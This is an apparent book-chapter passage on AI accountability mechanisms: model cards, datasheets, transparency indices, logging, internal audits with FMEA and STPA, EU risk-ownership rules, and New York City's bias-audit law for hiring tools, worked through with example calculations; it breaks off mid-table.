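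It may be able to act under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. The code of practice for those rules requires providers to assign ownership and oversight of serious risks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). A fine would still not compensate a company whose systems an agent had damaged. That company cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, even when the agent is already on sale, so it would have to prove fault under national law.

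## Model cards and datasheets: writing down what a system is for and where it fails

The EU's AI Act will require technical documentation for high-risk systems from December 2027 at the earliest, but researchers have been urging developers to write something similar since 2018. Before using hiring software to screen applicants, an employer could check such documents to find out whom the developer tested it on.

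### From datasheets to system cards

In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for the data that models learn from. It lists about 50 questions for a dataset's creators, such as whether the people in it consented, how much the workers who helped collect it earned, which tasks nobody should use it for, and who maintains it. The creators should read all the questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plans. The answers are mainly for developers deciding whether to use the dataset, though they may also help policymakers and the people whose data it contains.

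Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were in a separate section, so the researchers spread those questions among the other sections. They also reworded questions that invited a yes-or-no answer. After consulting lawyers, they stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead.

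*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- to two-page document describing a model. The model's developer fills in nine sections on the model's details, its intended use, factors that may affect its performance, how performance is measured, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations and caveats. The section on intended use also lists uses for which the model is unsuitable, like the warning label on a toy. The intended readers include engineers, companies choosing a model, policymakers, and people affected by a model, who might use its card to seek a remedy.

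"Model Cards for Model Reporting" asks developers to report results separately for different groups of people, and for combinations of groups. It illustrates why combinations matter with a failed lawsuit from 1976, in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. A model card with one figure for women and another for Black people could similarly hide poor results for Black women.

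In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2018) proposed a document that covers a whole AI service, which is closer to what a customer buys. They modeled it on the declarations of conformity that suppliers in many industries write about their products, often voluntarily. The provider describes the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance for customers to examine.

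The laboratories that build the most advanced models now publish system cards, which their own staff usually write and release with the model. *Knowledge Cards* (2026), which proposes another kind of documentation, describes system cards and FactSheets as extending the earlier documents to trustworthiness and the risks of deployment. A system card typically covers the model, the safeguards around it, and tests for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It can run to more than a hundred pages.

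A long system card can still leave outsiders unable to check its results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) studied 13 developers of large general-purpose models and found that they usually tested their main models extensively but often published too little for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, and a model that has already seen the questions may simply reproduce the answers. Developers of the most advanced models also rarely report results on standard tests of qualities such as fairness, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. Even a very long system card may therefore lack the comparison between groups that Mitchell and colleagues wanted on a two-page card.

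### A card for a hiring model

Suppose a developer sells a model that marks job applications as strong or weak. It tests the model on 10,000 past applications that experienced recruiters have also judged, and counts an error whenever the model disagrees with them. The model is wrong about 5 per cent of the 9,000 applicants in group A and 20 per cent of the 1,000 in group B. The overall error rate is

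(9,000 × 0.05 + 1,000 × 0.20) ÷ 10,000 = (450 + 200) ÷ 10,000 = 6.5 per cent.

This figure is accurate, but a developer that published it alone would not reveal that the model is four times as likely to be wrong about someone in group B. Group B makes up a tenth of the applicants but accounts for almost a third of the errors. The separate rates also help an employer whose applicants differ from those in the test. If half of its applicants belong to group B, the employer should expect an error rate of 12.5 per cent, nearly double the published figure.

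The card also needs to give the number of people tested in each group. If the developer had tested only 50 people from group B and found 10 errors, the rate would still be 20 per cent, but the usual margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. With 1,000 people it is about 2.5 points.

A short card for this model might look like this.

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Applicant screener, version 2.1, released 2 March 2026 |
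| Intended use | Helping recruiters decide which applications for warehouse jobs to read first |
| Excluded uses | Rejecting anyone whose application no recruiter has read; any other kind of job |
| Test data | 10,000 past applications for warehouse jobs, also judged by experienced recruiters |
| Errors | Group A: 5% of 9,000. Group B: 20% of 1,000 |
| Known weakness | Often marks applications with a gap in employment as weak |
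| Owner | Helen Marsh, head of product, who can withdraw the model |
| Next test due | 1 September 2026 |

People can compare each of these entries with what happened. If an employer automatically rejects every applicant marked weak, it has used the model in a way the card excludes and cannot plausibly blame the developer for failing to warn it. If the employer follows the card and the error rate for group B turns out to be 35 per cent, the developer has to explain why it differs from the rate on the card. If nobody has retested the model by September, Marsh has to explain why, and she cannot say that the decision belonged to another department.

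A vaguer card would protect the developer much better. It could list the intended use as "supporting recruitment", include a warning that results may vary between groups, and give a general email address. Almost nothing an employer did would contradict this card, and no particular person would have to answer for it. Mitchell and colleagues' template has fields for who developed the model and where to send questions, but not for a person with the power to withdraw the model.

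### The sections developers leave empty

Hugging Face encourages people who upload models to write cards for them. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. About 43 per cent (32,111) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

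| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained the model, which helps other engineers adapt it, but far fewer described where it fails. Those who reported test results tended to give a single figure for all the test data, like the 6.5 per cent above. Only 8.1 per cent of the sections on use discussed improper uses. The share of cards with a section on training was growing, while the share with sections on limitations and evaluation was falling.

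Many models on the site are probably experiments that nobody will use for anything important, so an empty section is not always a failure. It is more worrying that more than half of the cards for the most downloaded models had no evaluation section, because many people rely on those models.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) gives higher figures for a later sample of 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90 per cent covered performance measures and about 60 per cent covered out-of-scope uses, but only about 20 per cent covered how to interpret what the model does. The higher figures may reflect real improvement, but the two studies differed in how cards were chosen and sections counted.

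Large companies have more staff to write documentation, but by one measure they became less open in 2025. Wan and colleagues score each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses the sources of its training data or how often it enforces its usage rules. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. IBM, whose researchers had proposed FactSheets, scored 95, the highest so far, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta's score fell 29 points in a year and Mistral's fell 37. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, who uses their models, and what effects the models have.

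The fall in the average probably exaggerates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the researchers replaced many indicators and raised the standard for others. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, and the researchers had to gather the information on six companies themselves. Much of the improvement in 2024 had come from facts that companies first published in those reports, so some of the later fall may be due to fewer companies taking part.

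Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size.

The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues found that such companies disclosed much more than those with many consumer customers. One likely reason is that a business can demand documents before signing a large contract, while an individual subscriber cannot.

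### Logs as a record of what happened

A model card describes how a developer expects a model to behave, but an investigator needs a log to find out how it behaved on a particular day. A log is a file to which a program adds a line whenever something happens. For the hiring model, each line might give the time, model version, application number, score, whether a recruiter opened the application, and the final decision. The card rules out using the model to reject people whose applications nobody has read, and the log would show whether an employer had done so 4,000 times.

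In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) investigated what developers log. They picked 85 GitHub projects that used software libraries for privacy, fairness, explainability or security, or whose developers had discussed these topics. They classified a sample of 340 of the 2,937 logging statements (lines of code that write to a log) in these projects.

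| What the statement recorded | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No measurement, mostly messages for finding bugs | 249 | 73.2% |
| Training settings | 48 | 14.1% |
| Performance, such as accuracy | 17 | 5.0% |
| Model weights | 15 | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 11 | 3.2% |

None of the categories covers fairness, privacy or explainability, although 14 of the projects used fairness libraries. A developer on one of those projects could have calculated the error rate for each group and looked at it on a screen without recording it. Foalem and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, but only 22 replied. One said their logging did not support responsible AI at all "because the top-down commitment is missing".

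The result is striking because these projects had already shown some interest in responsible AI. But a sample of 340 could easily miss something that makes up well under 1 per cent of the statements, and developers may keep fairness results in separate reports. Many of the logged items, such as training settings, also come from building a model. Companies may log more once a system is making decisions about people, and public code on GitHub is a poor guide to what they log at that stage.

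Even a detailed log of decisions may not reveal discrimination. If the hiring model's log leaves out age, nobody can use it alone to compare older and younger applicants. The plaintiffs suing Workday face much the same difficulty. But if the log records every applicant's age, race and disability, a leak could do serious harm. An employer could reduce this risk by storing those details separately and letting only a few people combine them with the log.

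### Keeping the documents honest and current

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes scoring how fully developers report their tests, but warns that companies may treat a high score as evidence that the tests were good. The hiring model's developer, for example, could fill in every section after testing the model on the wrong kind of applicant. Deng and colleagues found that documentation has become more common in industry, and they want regulation to reward substantive accountability over following procedures. One way is for a regulator to repeat a developer's test. By running the model on 200 new applicants from group B, the regulator could fairly reliably tell a true error rate of 20 per cent from one of 35 per cent, and a developer who expected such a check would have good reason to report the rate accurately.

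Developers also have an incentive to leave out bad results. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains, and that it can expose the organisation behind it to legal risk. As with monitoring, a company that looks for problems produces evidence against itself, and it may lose customers to a competitor that never tested group B. Legally requiring both companies to test and report removes much of this problem, which is the best argument for giving these documents legal force.

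European law requires personal data to be accurate, and the AI Act also sets rules for training data. In *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 people who work with data for machine learning in 24 EU countries. To avoid defensive answers, the researchers asked about everyday tasks and problems, and never asked whether respondents complied with the law. Lack of documentation was the second most common problem, reported by 41 per cent, just behind missing values at 43 per cent.

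The survey also found that half of the respondents whose teams handled personal data knew about technologies that protect privacy, but only 41 per cent of the people who knew about them felt responsible for putting them into practice. Respondents who worked with their company's lawyers felt responsible for an average of 2.4 aspects of data protection, compared with 1.3 among those who did not.

Working with lawyers may make people take more responsibility, but companies may also assign lawyers to the teams with the most sensitive data. Respondents in healthcare, for instance, were far more engaged with data protection than those in technology companies. Wang and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts, and almost 30 per cent of their respondents worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees, so smaller companies may have worse problems than these figures suggest.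 The researchers recommend a named legal contact for every project and a named owner for each aspect of data quality. Both would cost little, and naming owners would make it harder for everyone to assume that a colleague was writing the documentation.

Documents also go out of date. Mitchell and colleagues describe a Google model that rates the toxicity of online comments. Its first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth did much better. A website that used the first version but read the card for the fifth would badly underestimate how often it was silencing gay users. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing generative models for fairness, describes model cards as weak at tracking changes between versions. It proposes Fairness Cards, which record the date of each test and the exact version of the questions so that anyone can compare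 a new model with an old one.

Software can do some of this work. Liang and colleagues found that 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact contained standard text inserted by a model-building tool. Wang and colleagues want tools to collect evidence while a team works, because reconstructing documentation later is laborious and often leaves gaps. They also suggest that a release should fail automatically if the results of a required check get worse. The hiring model's developer could have the software block the release of version 2.2 until the card contained new error rates for both groups.

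Gebru and colleagues, however, did not want datasheets to be automated, because they hoped that answering the questions would make people think. Their objection is persuasive only for some sections. A program can record a version number, a date and an error rate more reliably than a busy engineer can, but a person has to rule out using the model to reject applicants unread. Templates can at least prompt people to consider such limits at the right moment. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) proposes nudging developers to document their models, and Gebru and colleagues expected teams to write datasheets only if doing so fitted into their existing work.

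The hardest problem is that many readers cannot act on what they learn. A rejected applicant who somehow found the hiring model's card would learn that the model is often wrong about people like her, but she could not make the employer stop using it. The employer could refuse to buy the model, and a regulator with the right powers could order changes, but if neither reads the card, adding more detail will not help her. A law requiring developers to write this documentation helps her only if it also gives someone the power and staff to check it, or lets her use it as evidence in her own claim.

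### Whether documentation reduces harm

Liang and colleagues tested whether adding a detailed model card affects how often a model is downloaded. They chose 42 popular models whose cards were missing or very short, and one of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each, taking 40 minutes per card on average. They added the cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that got no new card.

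In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent, about the same as the 2.4 per cent rise in the comparison group. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29 per cent, while those of the comparison group did not change significantly. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving, and the holiday should have affected the comparison group too. The experiment gives some reason to think that a good card attracts users, but the larger batch does not support this.

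More downloads could either reduce harm or increase it. A clear card might help a hospital pick a model that suits its patients, or it might make a poor model look professional and lead more people to use it. The other studies measure how much companies disclose, what their code records and what practitioners say about their work. This research was not designed to test whether documentation reduces harm, and does not show that it does.

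The strongest case for documentation therefore still rests on reasoning about how people would use it. An employer that knows the error rate for group B can have recruiters read those applications more carefully, while one that sees only the overall figure of 6.5 per cent has no reason to. Researchers could test this by giving some employers the full card and others only the overall figure, then comparing how many good applicants from group B each set of employers rejected. The cards would be cheap to write, and most of the cost would come from having independent recruiters reread the rejected applications.

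## Internal audit and named risk owners inside a company

A model card prevents little harm unless somebody with the power to change the system reads it before release. Internal audit gives that job to employees outside the team that built the system. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes how such an audit could run alongside development. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google, including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who had led the work on model cards and datasheets.

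Outside auditors have found that facial analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. But they usually test a product after its release and see only the model's outputs. Employees can examine the training data and earlier versions of the model, which companies often protect as trade secrets, and they can act before anyone is harmed.

Because there is no accepted standard, the auditors measure the system against the company's own published principles. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that critics find such principles vague. A company could also make its audits easier to pass by promising less.

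### Five stages and a photo booth

Raji and colleagues illustrate the audit with an invented consulting firm, Company X, which has principles on transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One client wants photo booths that take the picture when a customer smiles. Another wants a tool for screening reports of child abuse.

| Stage | Main documents | Who writes them |
|---|---|---|
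| Scoping | Product requirements; statement of principles | Product team |
| | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment | Auditors |
| Mapping | Map of the people involved; notes from interviews with them | Auditors |
| Artifact collection | Model card; datasheet | Product team |
| | Checklist of required documents | Auditors |
| Testing | Test results; chart of ethical risks | Auditors |
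| Reflection | Plan for fixing problems | Auditors and engineers |
| | Summary report | Auditors |

During scoping, the auditors ask what the booth is for and whom it could affect, but barely examine the system. The booth seems harmless at first, since the worst likely outcome is an annoyed customer. During mapping, they find out who built each part, interview those people and start a list of possible failures. They realise that the booth will fail more often for autistic people and for people from cultures with different customs about smiling.

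The auditors then collect the documents. If any are missing, they may write them themselves or make the product team do it. The datasheet for the booth's training pictures shows that about 78 per cent of the faces belonged to people aged 45 or under.

In the testing stage, the auditors choose inputs that might make the system fail. They find that the booth works less well for some underrepresented groups, which conflicts with the fairness principle, and that its use of face data puts privacy at risk. In the reflection stage, they work out changes with the engineers. Company X could retrain the model on more varied faces, leave the smile trigger off unless a customer turns it on, and explain how it stores the pictures, and then approve the booth.

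The child abuse tool is much harder to approve. A false alarm takes up caseworkers' time and may separate a family that could have recovered, while a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. Company X might pause or cancel the project.

All the documents go into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, so people can later reconstruct the main decisions. Raji and colleagues say who writes each document but not who signs it, and signatures would make the file more useful. The product manager could sign the model card to take responsibility for its accuracy, and the head of audit could sign the summary report. An executive who launched the booth without retraining the model would sign a statement that she knew about the problem and accepted it.

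The framework also leaves open how well a system must perform before it is launched. If the camera responded to 95 per cent of younger customers' smiles and 88 per cent of older customers', the auditors and engineers could agree on both figures and still disagree about whether to launch it. Raji and colleagues note that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and suggest that companies could develop similar thresholds for ethical problems. A company would do best to set these thresholds before it sees the results.

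### Scoring two failures

The list of failures that the auditors start during mapping is a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method that engineers have used on the space shuttle and in American nuclear power plants. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) sets out the steps. A team lists everything the system has to do and how each function could go wrong. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe the effect is, how likely the cause is and how hard the failure is to detect. (The paper words the detection scale the other way round, which would score an obvious failure higher than a hidden one.) The team multiplies the three scores and deals with the failure with the highest product first.

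For the child abuse tool, two of the rows might look like this.

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a family whose child is safe | 7 | 9 | 3 | 189 |
| Misses a child in serious danger | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 |

False alarms are common, but a caseworker who visits the family will often notice the mistake. Missed cases are rare and very hard to detect because no caseworker visits those families.

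Under this method, the team should reduce false alarms first. The easiest way is to raise the score at which the tool flags a family, but the tool would then miss more children in danger. The numbers don't justify relying on a nine-point difference, and doing so could cause serious harm.

The scores are ordinal, so a severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 7, but nobody has established how much worse. The team could renumber the worst category from 10 to 12 without changing the order of severity. The missed child would then score 216 and come first, although the tool had not changed.

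Likelihood scores have the same problem. On one scale that aviation suppliers use, a 3 means about one failure in 100,000 and a 4 means about one in 10,000. A failure that moves from 3 to 4 becomes ten times as common, but its product rises by only a third. Multiplication also lets a low score offset a high one. A trivial failure with a severity of 2 would get the same 180 as the missed child if it happened constantly and was just as hard to detect.

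Teams can make this worse by averaging their scores when members disagree. *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a scoring guide on a Mississippi State University website, suggests that if one member says 2 and another says 6, the score should be 4. Suppose each step on the likelihood scale means ten times as many failures, with 2 standing for one in a million, 4 for one in 10,000 and 6 for one in 100. The average of the rates for 2 and 6 is about one in 200, which is 50 times the rate for 4. Averaging also hides the disagreement, and the member who said 6 may know something the others do not.

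The exercise is still worth doing, because it makes a team think about failures it might otherwise ignore. A company could avoid the worst mistakes by requiring action on every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, however low the product of its scores. Raji and colleagues' risk chart rates each risk only as high, mid or low, which is less precise but less misleading.

### Whether safety methods suit machine learning

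Raji and colleagues knew of nobody who had used FMEA to examine ethical risks in large-scale AI products. *Practices for Engineering Trustworthy Machine Learning Applications* (Serban, van der Blom and colleagues, 2021) asked about 14 practices and found low adoption of risk assessments and third-party audits, though it received only 42 complete responses.

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies in the summer of 2022. All of them assessed, managed or researched the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) with the example of a car tyre, then ten minutes discussing the method.

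She did the same with a newer method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which begins with the losses people want to avoid. The team maps who controls what and what information they get back, then asks how each action could be unsafe. In the child abuse case, a caseworker sees the tool's score and can open an investigation, so the team would ask what happens if she opens one needlessly, too late, or not at all. This can reveal a danger even when every component works, such as an accurate score that reaches the caseworker after she has gone home for the weekend.

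The practitioners strongly agreed that both methods would bring useful structure to their work. They also had doubts, some about basic steps of FMEA. One said that a large model has no clear boundaries between its functions, which makes it hard to list them. Another said that nobody could tell whether some risks were 10 per cent or 90 per cent likely, in which case the likelihood score would be little better than a guess. Participants also wondered how either method would work for a general-purpose model with no fixed use. Rismani and colleagues cite earlier work by Martelaro and colleagues, who concluded from eight interviews that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

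The booth and the child abuse tool are easier cases because each has a known purpose and known users. But even in these cases, the methods cannot determine whether a company should build the product at all. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. An FMEA might make the software slightly safer, but it would not answer the objection to automating the task.

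Many participants thought their own companies would hinder the use of the methods. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Where ethics reviews are voluntary, teams adopt them unevenly, and an ethics analyst said product teams resist changes because "they just want to launch the product". Reviewers may also lack the power to act on their findings, a complaint that practitioners have raised in other studies.

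These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, and the study did not test FMEA or STPA on a product. It shows that practitioners want more structure, but not that either method would help them catch more problems.

### Watching the system after release

Customers will use a product in ways no auditor has thought of, so someone has to keep checking it after release. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), and found that 23 per cent did not monitor their systems in operation.

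About three quarters of those who monitored had encountered problems, compared with about half of those who did not. Monitoring is unlikely to cause failures, so probably either people start monitoring after something goes wrong, or people who do not monitor miss problems. If the second explanation is even partly right, a manager who hears of no failures should first check whether anyone is monitoring.

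Sixty per cent of respondents said that finding and fixing a problem took two days or less, and about 40 per cent said three days or more. If a hiring model screens 500 applications a day, a fault that takes five days to fix can affect 2,500 applicants.

Practitioners mostly monitor accuracy, speed and computing resources. Far fewer monitor fairness, although software for it exists. One reason is the extra work, since people already struggle to set up monitoring tools and grow tired of false alarms. Another is missing data. A photo booth, like the hiring model's log, may have no record of anyone's age.

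The 77 per cent figure may also be too high. Naveed and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, direct messages and Prolific, and more than a third of them lived in Pakistan. Naveed and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues, which found that most models in operation were not monitored.

### Four responsibilities and who holds them

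An alert is useful only if it reaches someone who has to deal with it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to decide in advance who that is. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary and that developers can show they comply with the AI Act in other ways. The safety chapter is for developers of models that pose systemic risks, currently those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

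Measure 8.1 of the Code divides the work of managing these risks into four responsibilities. Developers must write a safety framework under the Code, and it must describe who holds each responsibility. The European Commission's October 2026 report on this part of the Code focuses on Measure 8.1 because it needs the most clarification.

Suppose a company is about to release a model that might help criminals break into computer systems. It could assign the four responsibilities as follows.

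| Responsibility | Holder | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board's risk committee, chaired by Ruth Adler | Questions the executives about the risk and their plans for it |
| Ownership | Omar Haddad, head of research | Manages the risk, including tests, safeguards and the response to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | Lena Fischer, chief risk officer | Helps assess the risk and checks that the safeguards keep working |
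| Assurance | Paul Okoro, head of internal audit | Examines whether all this is adequate and reports to the committee |

If Fischer resigns and nobody replaces her, the risk she was responsible for has no owner. Haddad's team might then give the model web access, which would make it more useful to criminals, without anyone reassessing the risk. Okoro could find the omission at his next audit, but that might be months after the release.

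Two names in one cell are a less obvious problem, because the risk seems to have more people looking after it. Suppose Haddad and the head of product jointly own the risk, and a customer reports an easy way around the safeguards. Haddad thinks it is a product complaint, the head of product thinks it is a research problem, and each assumes the other is dealing with it. The company could avoid this by making Haddad the owner until release and the head of product the owner afterwards, with a set date for the handover.

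One person can also hold conflicting responsibilities. If Fischer ran product development as well, she would be checking the safety of a launch on which her own success depended. The Code describes an allocation of responsibilities that it presumes to be sufficient, in which a large company's chief risk officer may not also be responsible for research or product development. The rules for smaller companies are looser.

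Even if a company fills in every cell, Haddad's responsibility for a risk is only nominal without the power to delay the release. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give the people responsible for risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. That list does not include the authority to stop a launch, so the company should write that authority into Haddad's job description.

This allocation resembles the three lines model in corporate risk management, in which managers own the risks, specialists support and challenge the managers, and internal auditors report to the board independently of both. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) observes that most big technology companies already have internal auditors, but that these auditors often neglect AI's risks to society. It recommends assigning a few of them to AI.

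### Pressure on the auditors

Okoro examines the work of the company that pays him. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, supports internal audit at the most advanced developers but warns that senior management can capture it. The usual protection is for the auditor to report directly to the board. This helps when executives are hiding a problem from the directors, but less when the directors are just as keen to launch. Schuett also suggests that auditors could take reports from whistleblowers, which would give them information that no executive had approved.

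Launch dates also create pressure. According to one of Rismani and colleagues' participants, some of the fixes that reviewers recommend take months or even years, and which ones go ahead depends partly on the product team's priorities. If Okoro reports a week before the launch, the company has to choose between an expensive delay and launching with a known risk. Raji and colleagues' audit helps here because it starts with the first product plans, when a team can still easily choose different training data. Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, so a company in a hurry may skip the early stages that would save it the most trouble.

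The findings also usually stay inside the company. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, complains that developers make important decisions about safety, such as when to stop testing, and need not disclose them as decisions. This is largely true for the public, but developers that follow the Code must keep track of their key decisions about systemic risk and show them to the Commission's AI Office on request. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to enforce the Act by demanding documents, running its own tests and requesting corrections. Okoro's report could help the Office know what to ask for.

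Even so, employees can see things that nobody else can. One engineer in Widder and Nafus's interviews, for example, watched a client's footage of garment workers. She was not an auditor, but an internal audit would make it somebody's job to look for such things. Outside assessors can offer more independence, but they depend on the company for comparable access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) leaves it to future research to clarify how auditors, safety teams, outside evaluators and boards should divide the work.

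None of these works measures how often an internal audit stops or changes a launch. Raji and colleagues invented the outcomes for the booth and the child abuse tool, and Rismani and colleagues' participants described how hard it was to get changes made but did not count how often they succeeded. Raji and colleagues also point to finance, aviation and pharmaceuticals, where companies have long used internal audits to control risk. But those industries also have strict regulators, so any success in controlling risk is not due to internal audits alone. Raji and colleagues call internal audits only one part of a broader system of checks.

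Outsiders would probably hear of few internal audit successes even if they were common, since companies have little reason to announce products they abandoned as unsafe. Without revealing trade secrets, a company could publish how many launches its auditors reviewed each year, how many it changed or delayed as a result, and how often executives overruled the auditors. A year with no delays might mean safe products or timid auditors, so the company would also need to report how many serious findings remained unresolved at launch.

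## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Companies seldom publish what their internal auditors find. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish an outside audit of some of the software they use to choose staff. The city was the first government in the world to mandate bias audits for commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024).

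### What employers have to do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. Such a tool uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation, and must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this second condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's.

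An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The audit compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It need not cover age or disability, so it would not supply the age figures that the plaintiffs suing Workday lack.

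The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website with the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that the tool will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but Local Law 144 does not require the employer to provide one.

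The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe up to $44,000 ($500 + 29 × $1,500). Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but note that the law does not specify whether each system, applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation.

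### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool picks 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women for interview. The ratio for women is

0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70.

American federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a guideline called the four-fifths rule. But an employer with a lower ratio may be able to justify its method, and one with a higher ratio may still lose a discrimination case.

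Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has complied and may keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city's rules include a sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which the ratio for Asian women is 0.33, but they don't require an employer to act on such a result.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that employers rarely use the median as their cutoff. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. Women's rate is then about 0.92 times men's. If the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and these are 130 men and 70 women, women's interview rate is about 0.54 times men's.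 The audit does not have to report this second ratio.

### How the data can change the ratio

In a small group, one person can change the ratio considerably. In another of the city's sample audits, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. A small group can also distort every other group's ratio if it has the highest rate. In the culture-fit example, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, which ties them for the highest rate, 75 per cent. If the fourth had also scored above the median, the ratio for white men would have fallen from 0.47 to 0.35, even with their own rate unchanged.

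The rules let auditors omit the ratio for any group making up less than 2 per cent of the data, as long as they explain why and publish the group's size and rate. This is reasonable for a group of 17 people, but in an audit of 10,000 applicants it would also let them omit the ratio for a group of 199, which is large enough to reveal a serious disparity. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

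Missing answers are a bigger problem, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. Suppose 50 more people applied in the first example and the employer does not know their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the extremes by assigning all unknown applicants to one group and leaving the other group's rate unchanged. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 28 of 150 women, or 19 per cent, and the ratio falls to 0.47. If it selected all 50, the rate for women is 52 per cent, and men become the disadvantaged group with a ratio of 0.77.

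In 83 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Where the audits gave enough information to calculate extremes, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that the unknown applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Employers normally know how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, and could narrow the range by publishing that number. If the tool selected 15 of the 50, the ratio for women would be between 0.52 and 0.93 by the same method.

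Finally, employers that use the same tool may pool their data. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Suppose the employer in the first example pools its data with a larger one.

| Data | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
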